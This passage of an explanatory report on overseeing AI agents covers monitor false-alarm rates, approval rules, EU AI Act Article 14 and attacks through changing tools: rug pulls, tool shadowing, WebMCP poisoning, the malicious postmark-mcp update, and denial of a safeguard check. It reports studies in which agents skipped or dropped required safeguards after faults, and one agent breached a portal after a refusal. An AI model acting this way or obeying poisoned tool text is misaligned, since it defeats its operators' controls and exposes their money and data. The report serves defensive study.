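Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 300 actions a day, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Over 100 days the agent takes 30,000 actions, and 30 are harmful. The monitor catches 24 of them and misses six. It also flags 1% of the 29,970 harmless actions, or about 300. The manager therefore receives about 324 alarms, of which 24 are real:

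24 ÷ 324 ≈ 7%

The monitor is still useful because the manager investigates about three alarms a day instead of reading 300 requests, and finds most of the harm. But after a dozen false alarms, the manager may dismiss a real one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that people frustrated by repeated false refusals may turn off the protection or give the agent broader permissions.

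Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real more than catching slightly more harm does. If Anthropic's two-step classifier performed as well on purchasing as it did on Anthropic's coding data, it would catch about 25 of the 30 harmful actions and raise about 120 false alarms, so 17% of its alarms would be real. The first step alone would catch 28 but raise more than 2,500 false alarms, so only about 1% would be real.

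### Choosing which actions need approval

The manager could instead review only actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Such actions seem to be rare for most agents. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, two or three of the purchasing agent's 300 daily actions would be irreversible. An agent whose job is to make payments would have more.

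Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, and 15 of them are payments, changes to bank details or emails containing confidential prices. At a minute each, a manager would need five hours a day to review every action, but only 15 minutes to review these. If 20 of the 30 harmful actions over 100 days are in this group, the manager also finds one harmful action in every 75 reviewed, instead of one in 1,000. The other ten go ahead without approval, and the company has to find them through monitoring or an audit, but they should be easier to repair.

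Human approval depends on asking about the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared approval rules in a simulation in which each prompt made the approver more likely to approve the next one. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks still succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The figures depend on how quickly the simulated approver tires, though a rule that covers payments but not email would leave a company's price list exposed.

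Designers or operators must also decide which actions need approval, as ASD's ACSC advises. If the purchasing agent made that decision, a forged email that led it to pay a new account could also lead it to classify the payment as routine. An honest mistake about a supplier would have the same effect. The agent can still stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more often on complex tasks. These questions can supplement the company's rule, but the agent shouldn't be able to remove a check the rule requires.

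The agencies advise extending an agent's freedom in stages, an approach known as graduated autonomy. The purchasing agent might begin by only preparing payments. If that goes well, the company could let it pay existing suppliers up to $500, provided their bank details haven't changed, and later raise the limit. The agencies also recommend withdrawing freedom after failures and having software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

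Even if the agent makes 1,000 payments without an error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. That might be acceptable for $500 payments but not for $50,000 ones. The record also provides little evidence about kinds of payment the agent has not yet made, so the company should extend the agent's freedom separately for each kind.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

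- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

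These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

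An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably would not. The purchasing company may still want the same powers to monitor, override and stop its payment agent, since the company will bear the loss if a payment goes wrong.

### Does approval make agents too slow?

Companies use agents to get work done quickly and without supervision, and making them wait for permission may seem to remove that benefit. Anthropic argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on fatigue supports it, as a person who approves 300 requests a day will probably read few of them properly.

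The loss in output is less certain. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, but teams that chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. Automated review is also much faster than human review. In tests by Wu and colleagues, their monitor typically took about three seconds to decide.

The objection is much weaker when a person approves only a few important actions. An invoice due on Friday can wait a few hours for approval. The agent can match invoices all morning, set aside 15 payments for the manager to review in the afternoon, and continue with other work in the meantime. The company still saves most of the clerk's labour. Reviewing payments in a batch can also cause fatigue, so the manager should see payments to new accounts or for unusual amounts first.

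Some purchases cannot wait for approval. A steel supplier might offer a scarce grade at a price that lasts ten minutes, with no cancellations, when no manager is available. The company could let the agent accept such offers from known suppliers up to a daily limit, which caps losses from mistakes or fraud. The agent would have to pass up offers above the limit, so the company should set it by weighing the bargains it would miss against the bad purchases it could afford.

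## How does switching tools defeat a fixed policy?

Approval rules and spending limits work only if the company knows what each tool does. Suppose the company reviews the purchasing agent's five tools on 1 March and writes a policy that permits all of them but limits payments to approved suppliers. This is a static policy, a decision made once about a known set of tools. By June the agent may have combined the tools in a way nobody considered, or worked around one that had stopped responding. The outside developers who maintain the tools may also have changed the tools' descriptions or code. In each case the agent can follow the policy and still do something the company never agreed to.

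### Permitted tools can combine into a forbidden act

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) describes a leak that needs no attacker and no faulty tool. A user asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one. The file contains an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The user then asks the agent to publish the whole project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent copies the file with one tool, then uploads the project, including the key, with another that runs Git commands. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku but don't report how often.

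The policy permitted both actions, and the user asked for both. A rule against copying configuration files would have prevented the leak but also blocked the normal way to start a project. A rule against publishing would make the agent useless for this job. The harm came from the file's contents, which a list of permitted tools does not cover.

The purchasing agent could make the same kind of mistake. A clerk asks it to find cheaper bolts. It looks up the current supplier's invoice, which shows a confidential discount, and then emails a competitor to ask whether they can beat the discounted price. The company allows the agent to look up invoices and to send mail. It could forbid the agent from sending mail after reading an invoice, but then the agent couldn't tell a supplier about an error in an invoice.

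Attackers can also arrange such combinations. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes "parasitic tool chains", in which every tool is legitimate but an attacker gets the agent to combine them in a harmful way. ASD's ACSC warns that even without an attacker, agents may link tools in sequences nobody anticipated and turn a small error into a large one.

Nobody can review every possible sequence of tool calls in advance. Five tools allow 25 different sequences of two calls and 3,125 sequences of five, not counting the different arguments each call might take. Most of these are harmless, but a sequence that was harmless once can leak a secret later.

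### An agent can drop a safeguard when it changes route

When a tool fails, an ordinary program usually stops or follows steps that a programmer wrote for that failure, while an agent looks for another way to finish the task. This makes agents useful when services are unreliable, but the new method may leave out a safety check that the old one included.

Suppose the company tells the purchasing agent to compare every bill with its invoice records before paying. If the invoice service is down, the agent could wait or ask the clerk, but it could also pay the amount stated in the supplier's email. The static policy wouldn't stop that payment, because it permits payments to approved suppliers and the rule about checking first exists only in the agent's instructions.

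In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave in this situation. They wrote 12 tasks, four each for changing files, uploading files and querying databases. Each task had an explicit safeguard, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a file for sensitive information before uploading it. Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba made 756 attempts at the tasks. In a third of the runs everything worked, in another third the researchers introduced faults at random, and in the rest they made the service that provided the safeguard fail. They then inspected the files, uploads and queries directly to see whether the agent had acted without the safeguard.

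| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Acted without the safeguard | Dropped the safeguard after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the safeguard | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Agents dropped the safeguard after a fault in 41 of the runs with targeted faults and 9 of those with random ones, partly because they ran into the targeted faults more often. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so a manager who checked only the result would not have noticed that the safeguard was gone.

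At least as worrying, the agent skipped a required safeguard in a third of the runs without faults. Rerouting therefore makes an existing problem worse. A company can't rely on written instructions to enforce a safeguard, even when all its services are working.

The models also differed greatly. DeepSeek Flash kept the safeguard in all 36 runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but only because it often ignored the safeguard from the start, in 25 of 36 runs. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the overall rates may not apply to the best current models.

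Telling the agent about the failure did not reliably help. In a second experiment with four of the models, Ma and colleagues varied how the failed service reported its status, and sometimes gave the agent a signed record it could verify. In 68 runs, the agent verified that the safeguard was not in place and went ahead anyway. Some models dropped the safeguard more often when the service could fail repeatedly. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

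An attacker can exploit this without giving the agent any instructions. Many online services limit how many requests a customer can make, and several programs may share one limit. Someone who controls another program on the same account could use up the limit, so that the check cannot run while the payment service still works. A false bill that the check would have caught is then more likely to be paid.

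A refusal can have the same effect as a fault. OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal after the site refused it information. If the payment tool rejects an account that isn't on the approved list, the purchasing agent might email a colleague in the accounts department to ask for the transfer. If the colleague agreed, the money would leave the company even though the limit on the payment tool was still in force.

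### A tool's description can change after approval

Because the model reads every tool's description, whoever writes a description can influence the model. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) points out that an MCP server can show a harmless description when the user approves a tool and replace it later, which is called a rug pull. On 1 March, the description of the purchasing agent's search tool might say only that it searches the web. In June it might also tell the agent to include the latest invoice with every search, which would send the company's prices to whoever runs the tool.

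*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduced a rug pull with a standard software kit for building MCP servers. The user approved a tool that listed the files in a folder. When the agent's software requested the list of tools a second time in the same session, the tool's description contained new instructions, and the protocol gave no signal that anything had changed.

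The changed description can affect how an agent uses other tools. Invariant Labs connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious one that offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained the claim that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent every email to that address, even when the user named a different recipient. It used only the trusted email tool, and the change was visible in its log only in the arguments of the calls.

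This is shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, also reports a second meaning, in which a malicious server intercepts calls meant for a trusted one. In either case, a company that carefully reviewed its email tool would miss the attack, because it comes from another tool or server. The search tool's description could redirect the purchasing agent's emails just as easily.

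#### Changing tools on a web page

Tools can change even faster on a web page. WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent, such as one that shows the shopping cart and one that completes the purchase. Many pages also run scripts from other companies, such as scripts that display ads. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker who controlled one of these scripts could do to the tools.

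GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on four tasks: searching a collection of articles, emailing a sales report, checking out of an online shop and updating a driver. Some attacks replaced a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name. Others added a malicious tool and described it as a normal part of the work, for instance as a required step before sending an email. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

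| Attack | Success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool before the agent first uses it | 94% | 18% |
| Register a false tool before the real one | 100% | 17% |
| Describe a malicious tool as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Hide that instruction in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combine a false tool with a misleading description | 61% | 85% |

Hijacking nearly always worked, but it usually wrecked the task, so a user would probably notice. Lee and colleagues attribute the failed tasks to how they built the false tools, and note that a better imitation could return a believable answer. Misleading descriptions worked less often, but the user usually got what they had asked for and had little reason to suspect anything. The very long description worked on Gemini 72% of the time but never on Claude Opus 4.6.

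Timing limited both kinds of attack. In a follow-up test, replacing a tool always succeeded before the agent started work, but never after the agent had fetched its list of tools. Adding a tool with a misleading description could still work later in the task, though less often. It succeeded 82% of the time before the agent had handled any sensitive data, 62% of the time afterwards, and 28% of the time just before the final step.

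A fixed allow list would stop some of these attacks. If the purchasing agent could call only its five approved tools by name, it could not call a new tool that a web page described as a compulsory audit. But the list would not help if the page replaced an approved tool with another of the same name. The experiments used a software substitute for WebMCP because Chrome's own version was not yet widely available, so results in an ordinary browser could differ.

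#### Ordinary changes to tools

Most changes to tools are probably routine maintenance, but they can still outdate a policy. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive releases and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, a directory that agents' software can use to find servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed the description, software packages or network addresses they advertised, and 40.6% had made a silent change, meaning that the server kept its identifiers while something behind them changed. Many silent changes may be only reworded descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping the same name, so an agent that looked them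 up by name would send its data to the new host. The registry doesn't record the definitions of individual tools, so it can't show when one changes.

Changing the arguments a tool accepts can matter more than changing its description. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets agents run commands on a computer. Version 0.1.34 of its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would consider the update compatible. But a company might have written its list of safe commands for one shell, and the same text can do something different in another.

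Suppose the purchasing agent's payment tool accepts a supplier's name and an amount, and looks up the bank account itself. The company allows payments only to approved suppliers, which the software enforces by checking the name. An update adds an optional argument for a different bank account, so that suppliers can receive refunds separately. A payment to "the bolt supplier" with a fraudster's account number now passes the check.

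Across 604 releases of 39 public servers, Ameur and colleagues found 580 changes to tools that kept all old calls valid. Of these, 412 widened what the tool would accept. Some widening matters little for security, such as an argument that only limits how many results come back. But at least 76 of the changes added or widened an argument that affected what the tool acted on, where data went or how a command ran, and 129 let a tool accept extra arguments that its definition didn't list, which no policy can name in advance. Most of the 76 came from six servers, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such changes are overall. The researchers also looked at eight programs that connect agents to MCP servers or scan those servers. They found none that asked the user to approve a tool again because it accepted more than before, although they could not determine what two of the programs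 did.

Even an identical call can have a different effect when the tool's version changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two versions of GitHub's own MCP server. Both let an agent create a repository (a place to store a project) by giving only a name. Version 1.3 makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private. The update made the tool safer, but an agent that relies on the new default could publish confidential work if an administrator restores the old version.

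### The code can change while the description stays the same

A company might compare each tool's name, description and arguments with the ones it approved. This would expose a rug pull, but the description is only the developer's account of the code, and it may be incomplete from the start. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes a file, as its description says, but also reports the file's size to a separate monitoring service. An accurate description may also become false after an update.

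The best-documented malicious update to an MCP server happened in September 2025. The server, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. A developer had published it on npm, a public library of software packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark confirmed this account and said it had nothing to do with the package, whose developer was impersonating the company.

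If the purchasing agent had used this package, its emails to suppliers would have looked normal. The agent would have called the same tool with the same arguments and received the same confirmation, but the developer would have received a copy of every order and price. When Koi contacted him, he deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from computers that already had it.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi guessed, based on 1,500 downloads a week, that about 300 organisations were affected and that the package was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports only 1,643 downloads in total, and a download does not mean that anyone used the package. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload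 to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which conflicts with Koi's suggestion that the package had earned its users' trust over a long period. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the developer released 15 harmless versions in two days, so a long version history is poor evidence that a tool is trustworthy.

#### The tool update gap

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on seven agent frameworks (the software that runs the agent loop): Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. They call the weakness the "tool update gap" because a framework may keep trusting a tool after its code has changed.

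They classify attacks by when the harmful part arrives and by whether the tool's code does the harm itself or a piece of text causes the model to do it. To compare the four combinations, they built a simple tool that tidied text formatting. In the attack that interested them most, the agent first received a harmless version. An update then kept the tool's name, description, arguments and normal result, but added a harmful action each time the agent used it. The updated tool sent a file of fake passwords to a test server, placed an order the user hadn't requested, or overwrote an unrelated note. The table gives each attack's average success rate across the seven frameworks and three harmful goals.

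| When the harmful part arrives | The tool's own code does the harm | Text in the description persuades the model to do it |
|---|---|---|
| In the first version | 0% | About 3% |
| In a later update | 100.0% | 20.2% |

The agents completed the user's task in 99.6% of the runs with a malicious code update. These figures come from the main comparison, which used one model and one tool. The paper's headline figures are slightly lower, at 97.6% for attack success and 95.9% for completing the user's task. Results were also slightly lower in tests with other models and tools.

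The attack succeeds so often because the harmful code runs whenever the agent uses the tool, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. With a tool that analysed spreadsheets, the agent sometimes passed badly formatted data, and the tool failed before it reached either the analysis or the harmful code. The 97.6% success rate therefore mostly measures how reliably agents use an ordinary tool. It doesn't measure a criminal's chance of success, because the experiment gave the attacker control over the tool's updates from the start, whereas a real attacker would have to write a popular tool or take over someone else's.

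More importantly, all seven frameworks ran the new code under the permission they had granted to the old code. Some asked for confirmation before individual calls, which the test software gave automatically. A careful person would probably have approved the calls too, since each was a request to tidy up a piece of text, and approving a call doesn't involve looking at the code behind it.

The low rates for tools that were malicious from the start also need caution, because Kan and colleagues had added an automatic code review before first use, which the frameworks don't include by default. This review kept out nearly all of these tools. The comparison shows why an attacker would send a harmless version first if a company reviews tools only once, but it doesn't show that new tools are safe in ordinary use.

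Changing a tool's description gave much less consistent results than changing its code, because the attack then depended on the model following the description. With the same underlying model, Claude Code made the extra harmful call in 297 of 300 tasks, while OpenCode never made it. The researchers suggest that the frameworks' own instructions to the model may explain the difference.

#### Changes on someone else's server

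A tool's behavior can change even if a company refuses all updates, because many tools depend on a service that someone else runs. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real MCP tools over eleven weeks while keeping the version numbers fixed. Seven of the tools began to give different responses. The study doesn't suggest that anyone meant harm, but an attacker could change a remote service in the same way.

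Companies faced this problem before language models became common. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after it had passed review. The risk is greater with an agent, because it may use the changed tool hundreds of times without supervision and with access to a company's mail and money.

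### Permission can outlast the check

A policy can also fail when the tools stay the same but the permission changes. If software checks permissions only at startup, ASD's ACSC warns, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. In the agencies' example, an agent that handles customer support requests relies on an outside scheduling component, which receives broad access at the start. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the stored approval, the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check for every request.

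The purchasing agent could act on an outdated permission even if no one attacks it. At nine o'clock, it loads the list of approved suppliers. At ten, a manager suspends the bolt supplier for suspected fraud. At eleven, the agent pays the supplier because its copy of the list still includes them.

Security engineers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, such as the system's list of passwords. The program then writes to a file the user had no right to change. Ma and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Bishop and Dilger on this problem. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access, is older.

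In an ordinary program, the gap between reading a record and acting on it may last a fraction of a second. An agent may spend minutes in that gap reasoning and calling other tools, or wait all afternoon for a manager's approval. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study devoted to this flaw in agents, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*. On its 66 tasks, 12% of runs contained the flaw before the researchers added any protection. They built the tasks to study this problem, so the rate in everyday work could be quite different.

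*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines a faster version in web-browsing agents. The agent looks at a page and decides where to click, but the page changes before the click takes effect. The purchasing agent might try to confirm an order for 500 bolts but accept an extended warranty that has just appeared in the same place.

*The Detour Is the Danger* also tested stale permissions directly, in 112 cases involving file changes, uploads, database queries and payments. In each case, permission changed after the system had approved a plan but before the final action, for example because the permission had expired or someone had withdrawn it. A static version of the paper's software, which did not recheck permissions, rejected none of the actions, while a version that checked the current permission immediately before each action rejected all 112.

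When the fee on a payment rose from 20 to 21, the static version treated the earlier approval as invalid. But it was not designed to check whether the person who gave the approval still had the authority to give it. The difference between 0 and 112 therefore demonstrates the mechanism, in a test where scripts rather than a model chose the actions. It doesn't show how often permissions become outdated in a real company.

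A rug pull or a malicious update exploits the same gap over a longer period. The company checks the tool in March, but by June the agent is using a changed version. Checking again before each call would not solve every problem. When the purchasing agent reveals one supplier's discount to another, its permissions to read invoices and send mail are both up to date, so a check that looks at each call separately will allow both.

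### When a fixed policy still holds

The policies in these examples fail because they name a tool but leave out something that matters, such as its code, its arguments or its effect in combination with other tools. A fixed policy that restricts the effect directly can still work when tools change, provided the agent and its tools can't get around it.

A sandbox with no network connection is the simplest example. It would have stopped the coding agent from publishing the API key, regardless of which tools the agent used or what their code did. But it would also have stopped the agent from publishing the project, which the user had asked it to do. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off such a restriction quickly because it gets in the way of their work. This prediction isn't based on measurement, but it is consistent with the evidence that many people turn off approval prompts.

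The company could similarly protect its payments by asking its bank to accept transfers from the agent's account only to 40 registered bank accounts, and never more than $5,000 a day. The bank would enforce these limits outside the agent's reach, so a new description, a malicious update or an extra argument in the payment tool could not cause the agent to send money to a 41st account. The agent could still pay the wrong registered supplier or pay a bill that the company disputes, but the company could lose at most $5,000 a day this way.

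These restrictions would delay some payments. The agent couldn't pay a new supplier until someone had registered the account, and an urgent order for $6,000 would have to wait for a person. If the list is too short, staff will keep asking for exceptions, but adding every supplier the company might ever need would weaken the protection.

The restriction also has to cover the right effect. Suppose the company had used postmark-mcp and allowed it to connect only to Postmark's servers. This fixed network rule would not have prevented the theft, because the malicious code added a hidden recipient to each email and sent it through the normal mail service. A fixed list of permitted recipients, enforced by the mail service itself, would have blocked the copies, but it would also have stopped the purchasing agent from writing to any supplier not yet on the list.

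## Which controls hold when tools change?

A company can refuse to run any tool that differs from the version it approved. This keeps new code out, but the agent can still misuse the approved tool. Alternatively, the company can let tools change and check the agent's calls to them, which can stop a payment to the wrong account but can't reveal hostile code inside an approved tool. A purchasing agent that handles real money needs both its tool versions and its calls checked.

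### Approving an exact version

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The company can store the hash of each tool it approves and have the harness compare the tool against that hash before running it. If the hash has changed, the tool stays off until someone approves the new version. This is called version pinning, and the programs that install software libraries already use it.

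MCP has no such check built in. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* recommends storing a hash of the tool's definition and asking the user again if the definition changes. It also recommends identifying a tool by its server as well as its name, so that another server can't take over a trusted tool by copying the name.

These measures would stop a rug pull, but not an update that changes only the code. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend hashing the code together with its dependencies (the other software packages it uses) and granting permission to that exact code instead of to the tool's name.

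A hash covers only the files the company has. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a server that loads its main code from an outside site. An attacker who replaces the code on that site changes what the tool does, while the company's copy of the server still matches its approved hash. If the invoice service runs entirely on another firm's computers, the company has no code to hash.

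Developers can also sign their releases. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a signature proves who published a release but does not guarantee anything about what the code does with the data it receives. The developer of postmark-mcp published the malicious version himself, so he could have signed it too.

#### Deciding whether an update is safe

A hash shows that code has changed, but not whether the change is hostile. Rejecting every update would also be unsafe, because some fix security flaws. Kan and colleagues tested three ways to automate the decision of whether to accept an update, on the three malicious updates from their attack tests.

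One method accepted an update if the new file closely resembled the approved one, but no similarity cut-off separated malicious updates from harmless ones. A cut-off strict enough to stop all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of 40 harmless ones, including every update that added a feature. A cut-off loose enough to accept all the harmless updates stopped only one of the malicious ones. An attack may need only a few lines of code, while a useful new feature may need hundreds.

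Having a language model read the code worked much better when the code was readable, rejecting 98.3% of the malicious updates. Scrambling the code with PyArmor to make it hard to read cut the rejection rate to 6.7%, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. A company could refuse all scrambled code. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector rejected all three scrambled attacks, but it also rejected all 20 harmless updates that had been scrambled. Rejecting harmless updates may be acceptable for a payment tool, since the company can choose a developer who supplies readable code.

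The third method ran each tool in isolation and monitored its behavior. It raised an alert in all 30 tests of malicious updates and in none of the 30 tests of harmless tools, even when the code was scrambled. But it missed an update that behaved well in the test environment and attacked only in ordinary use. In a separate test with long documents, each run took about 113 seconds and cost less than one US cent. Kan and colleagues count this time and cost as a drawback, though it hardly matters for a company with five tools. Choosing test inputs that would trigger a hidden attack is harder.

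Since some hostile updates will pass review, Kan and colleagues also recommend limiting which files an approved tool can open and which network addresses it can contact. These limits reduce the damage from a hostile update, although they would not have stopped postmark-mcp.

Even a reviewer who fully understands a tool's code may not be able to tell whether the tool is safe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give the example of an add-on that emails whatever text the model writes. Its code never changes, but the written guidance that comes with it may either supply a fixed template or tell the model to include a password. They prove that if a review produces the same evidence for a safe version and a leaking one, it cannot justify exempting either from later checks. They therefore check each call just before it runs, when its arguments are known.

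### Hiding tools and checking every call

The simplest check on calls limits which tools an agent may use. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent carries a signed token that states its role. When the agent requests its list of tools, the proxy returns only those whose tags its role allows. The proxy checks the tag again when the agent calls a tool, in case hostile text has given the agent the name of a hidden one.

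Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a forbidden tool. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The table shows how often three models chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | All tools visible, prompt lists the permitted ones | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
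| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy's 0% follows from its design, because an agent can't use a tool that the proxy refuses to run. The other figures are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the test forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. When only the prompt restricted them, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B declined 13% of the time, so a company can't assume its model will decline as reliably as Claude.

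The guarantee also depends on several things outside the model. Whoever issues the tokens must be honest and keep the signing key secret, or an attacker could claim any role. The tool registry must be free of tampering, including hostile descriptions from an MCP server. The agent must not be able to pass its work to another agent with wider permissions.

When tools change, the assumption about the registry matters most. The proxy would block an untagged tool, such as one offered by a web page. But an approved payment tool that receives a malicious update keeps its tag and passes both checks. The proxy also can't tell a good payment from a bad one, and the purchasing agent needs its payment tool every day.

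### Permissions for a single task

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses the second problem by giving the agent permissions for one task at a time. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 1042. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the clerk's request and a list of tools that the company has reviewed, but no emails or web pages. It writes a permission for one payment. The amount must come from the invoice record, and the account number from the company's supplier register. Ordinary software then compares each of the agent's calls with this permission.

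A forged email might lead the agent to pay the right amount to a new account. An allow list would let the payment through because the tool is approved, but ToolFence would block it because the account number did not come from the register. ToolFence would also block a second payment of the same invoice, because the permission covers only one.

A permission written in advance will leave out some legitimate steps. If an invoice turns out to be in euros, the agent may need a tool that looks up exchange rates. ToolFence sends the request for that tool to an isolated model, which can approve a further permission, and the software then checks the call again. In one test under attack, agents completed 44.3% of tasks with this feature, 35.8% without it, and 40.1% with no defence. Removing the checks on arguments, rather than this feature, raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

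This design also handles several kinds of tool change. A rewritten description may influence what the agent proposes, but it can't create a permission, because permissions depend on the reviewed list. A call that uses a newly added argument fails because the permission doesn't mention it. That would catch the updated payment tool that accepted a different bank account. On MCPTox, a set of attacks that work through tool descriptions, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 38.1% to 6.1% with Qwen3-max. It would not detect a change in the tool's code, because it checks only the call.

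Attacks spread over many steps were much harder to stop. With Qwen3-max, they succeeded 76.3% of the time without a defence and 29.4% with one. Li and colleagues found that hints scattered across several records could make a malicious action look necessary for the work, so the reviewing model approved it.

ToolFence also can't prevent an attack when the attacker has deceived the user. In one test, the user asked for a payment to a new landlord but gave the attacker's account, and ToolFence let the payment through. A clerk who types in an account number from a fraudulent phone call would cause the same failure.

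### Tracking what the agent has read

ToolFence checks where the important arguments of a tool call came from. Information-flow control extends this idea to all the data an agent handles. Software labels the data by trust or secrecy, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and restricts what labelled data may influence or where it may go. *SPA* (2026) describes confidentiality rules, which keep secret data away from people who aren't allowed to see it, and integrity rules, which keep untrusted data from influencing important actions.

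#### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 applied the method to agents. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. The other processes emails and other untrusted material but can't call tools. CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

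*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses two weaknesses that Garby and colleagues found. First, CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might start with "disputed = no" and change it to "yes" only if an email mentions a dispute. If no email does, the "no" keeps its trusted label, even though a supplier could have produced that answer by not mentioning a dispute. Second, CaMeL retries after a failure, and the pattern of refusals can reveal information about the hidden data.

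*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop. If the purchasing agent read a supplier's email directly, its whole context would become untrusted, and FIDES would block any later payment. FIDES therefore stores the email separately and shows the model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the text. It can also send a question about the email to an isolated second model and restrict the answer to yes or no, which makes it hard to pass on a hidden instruction.

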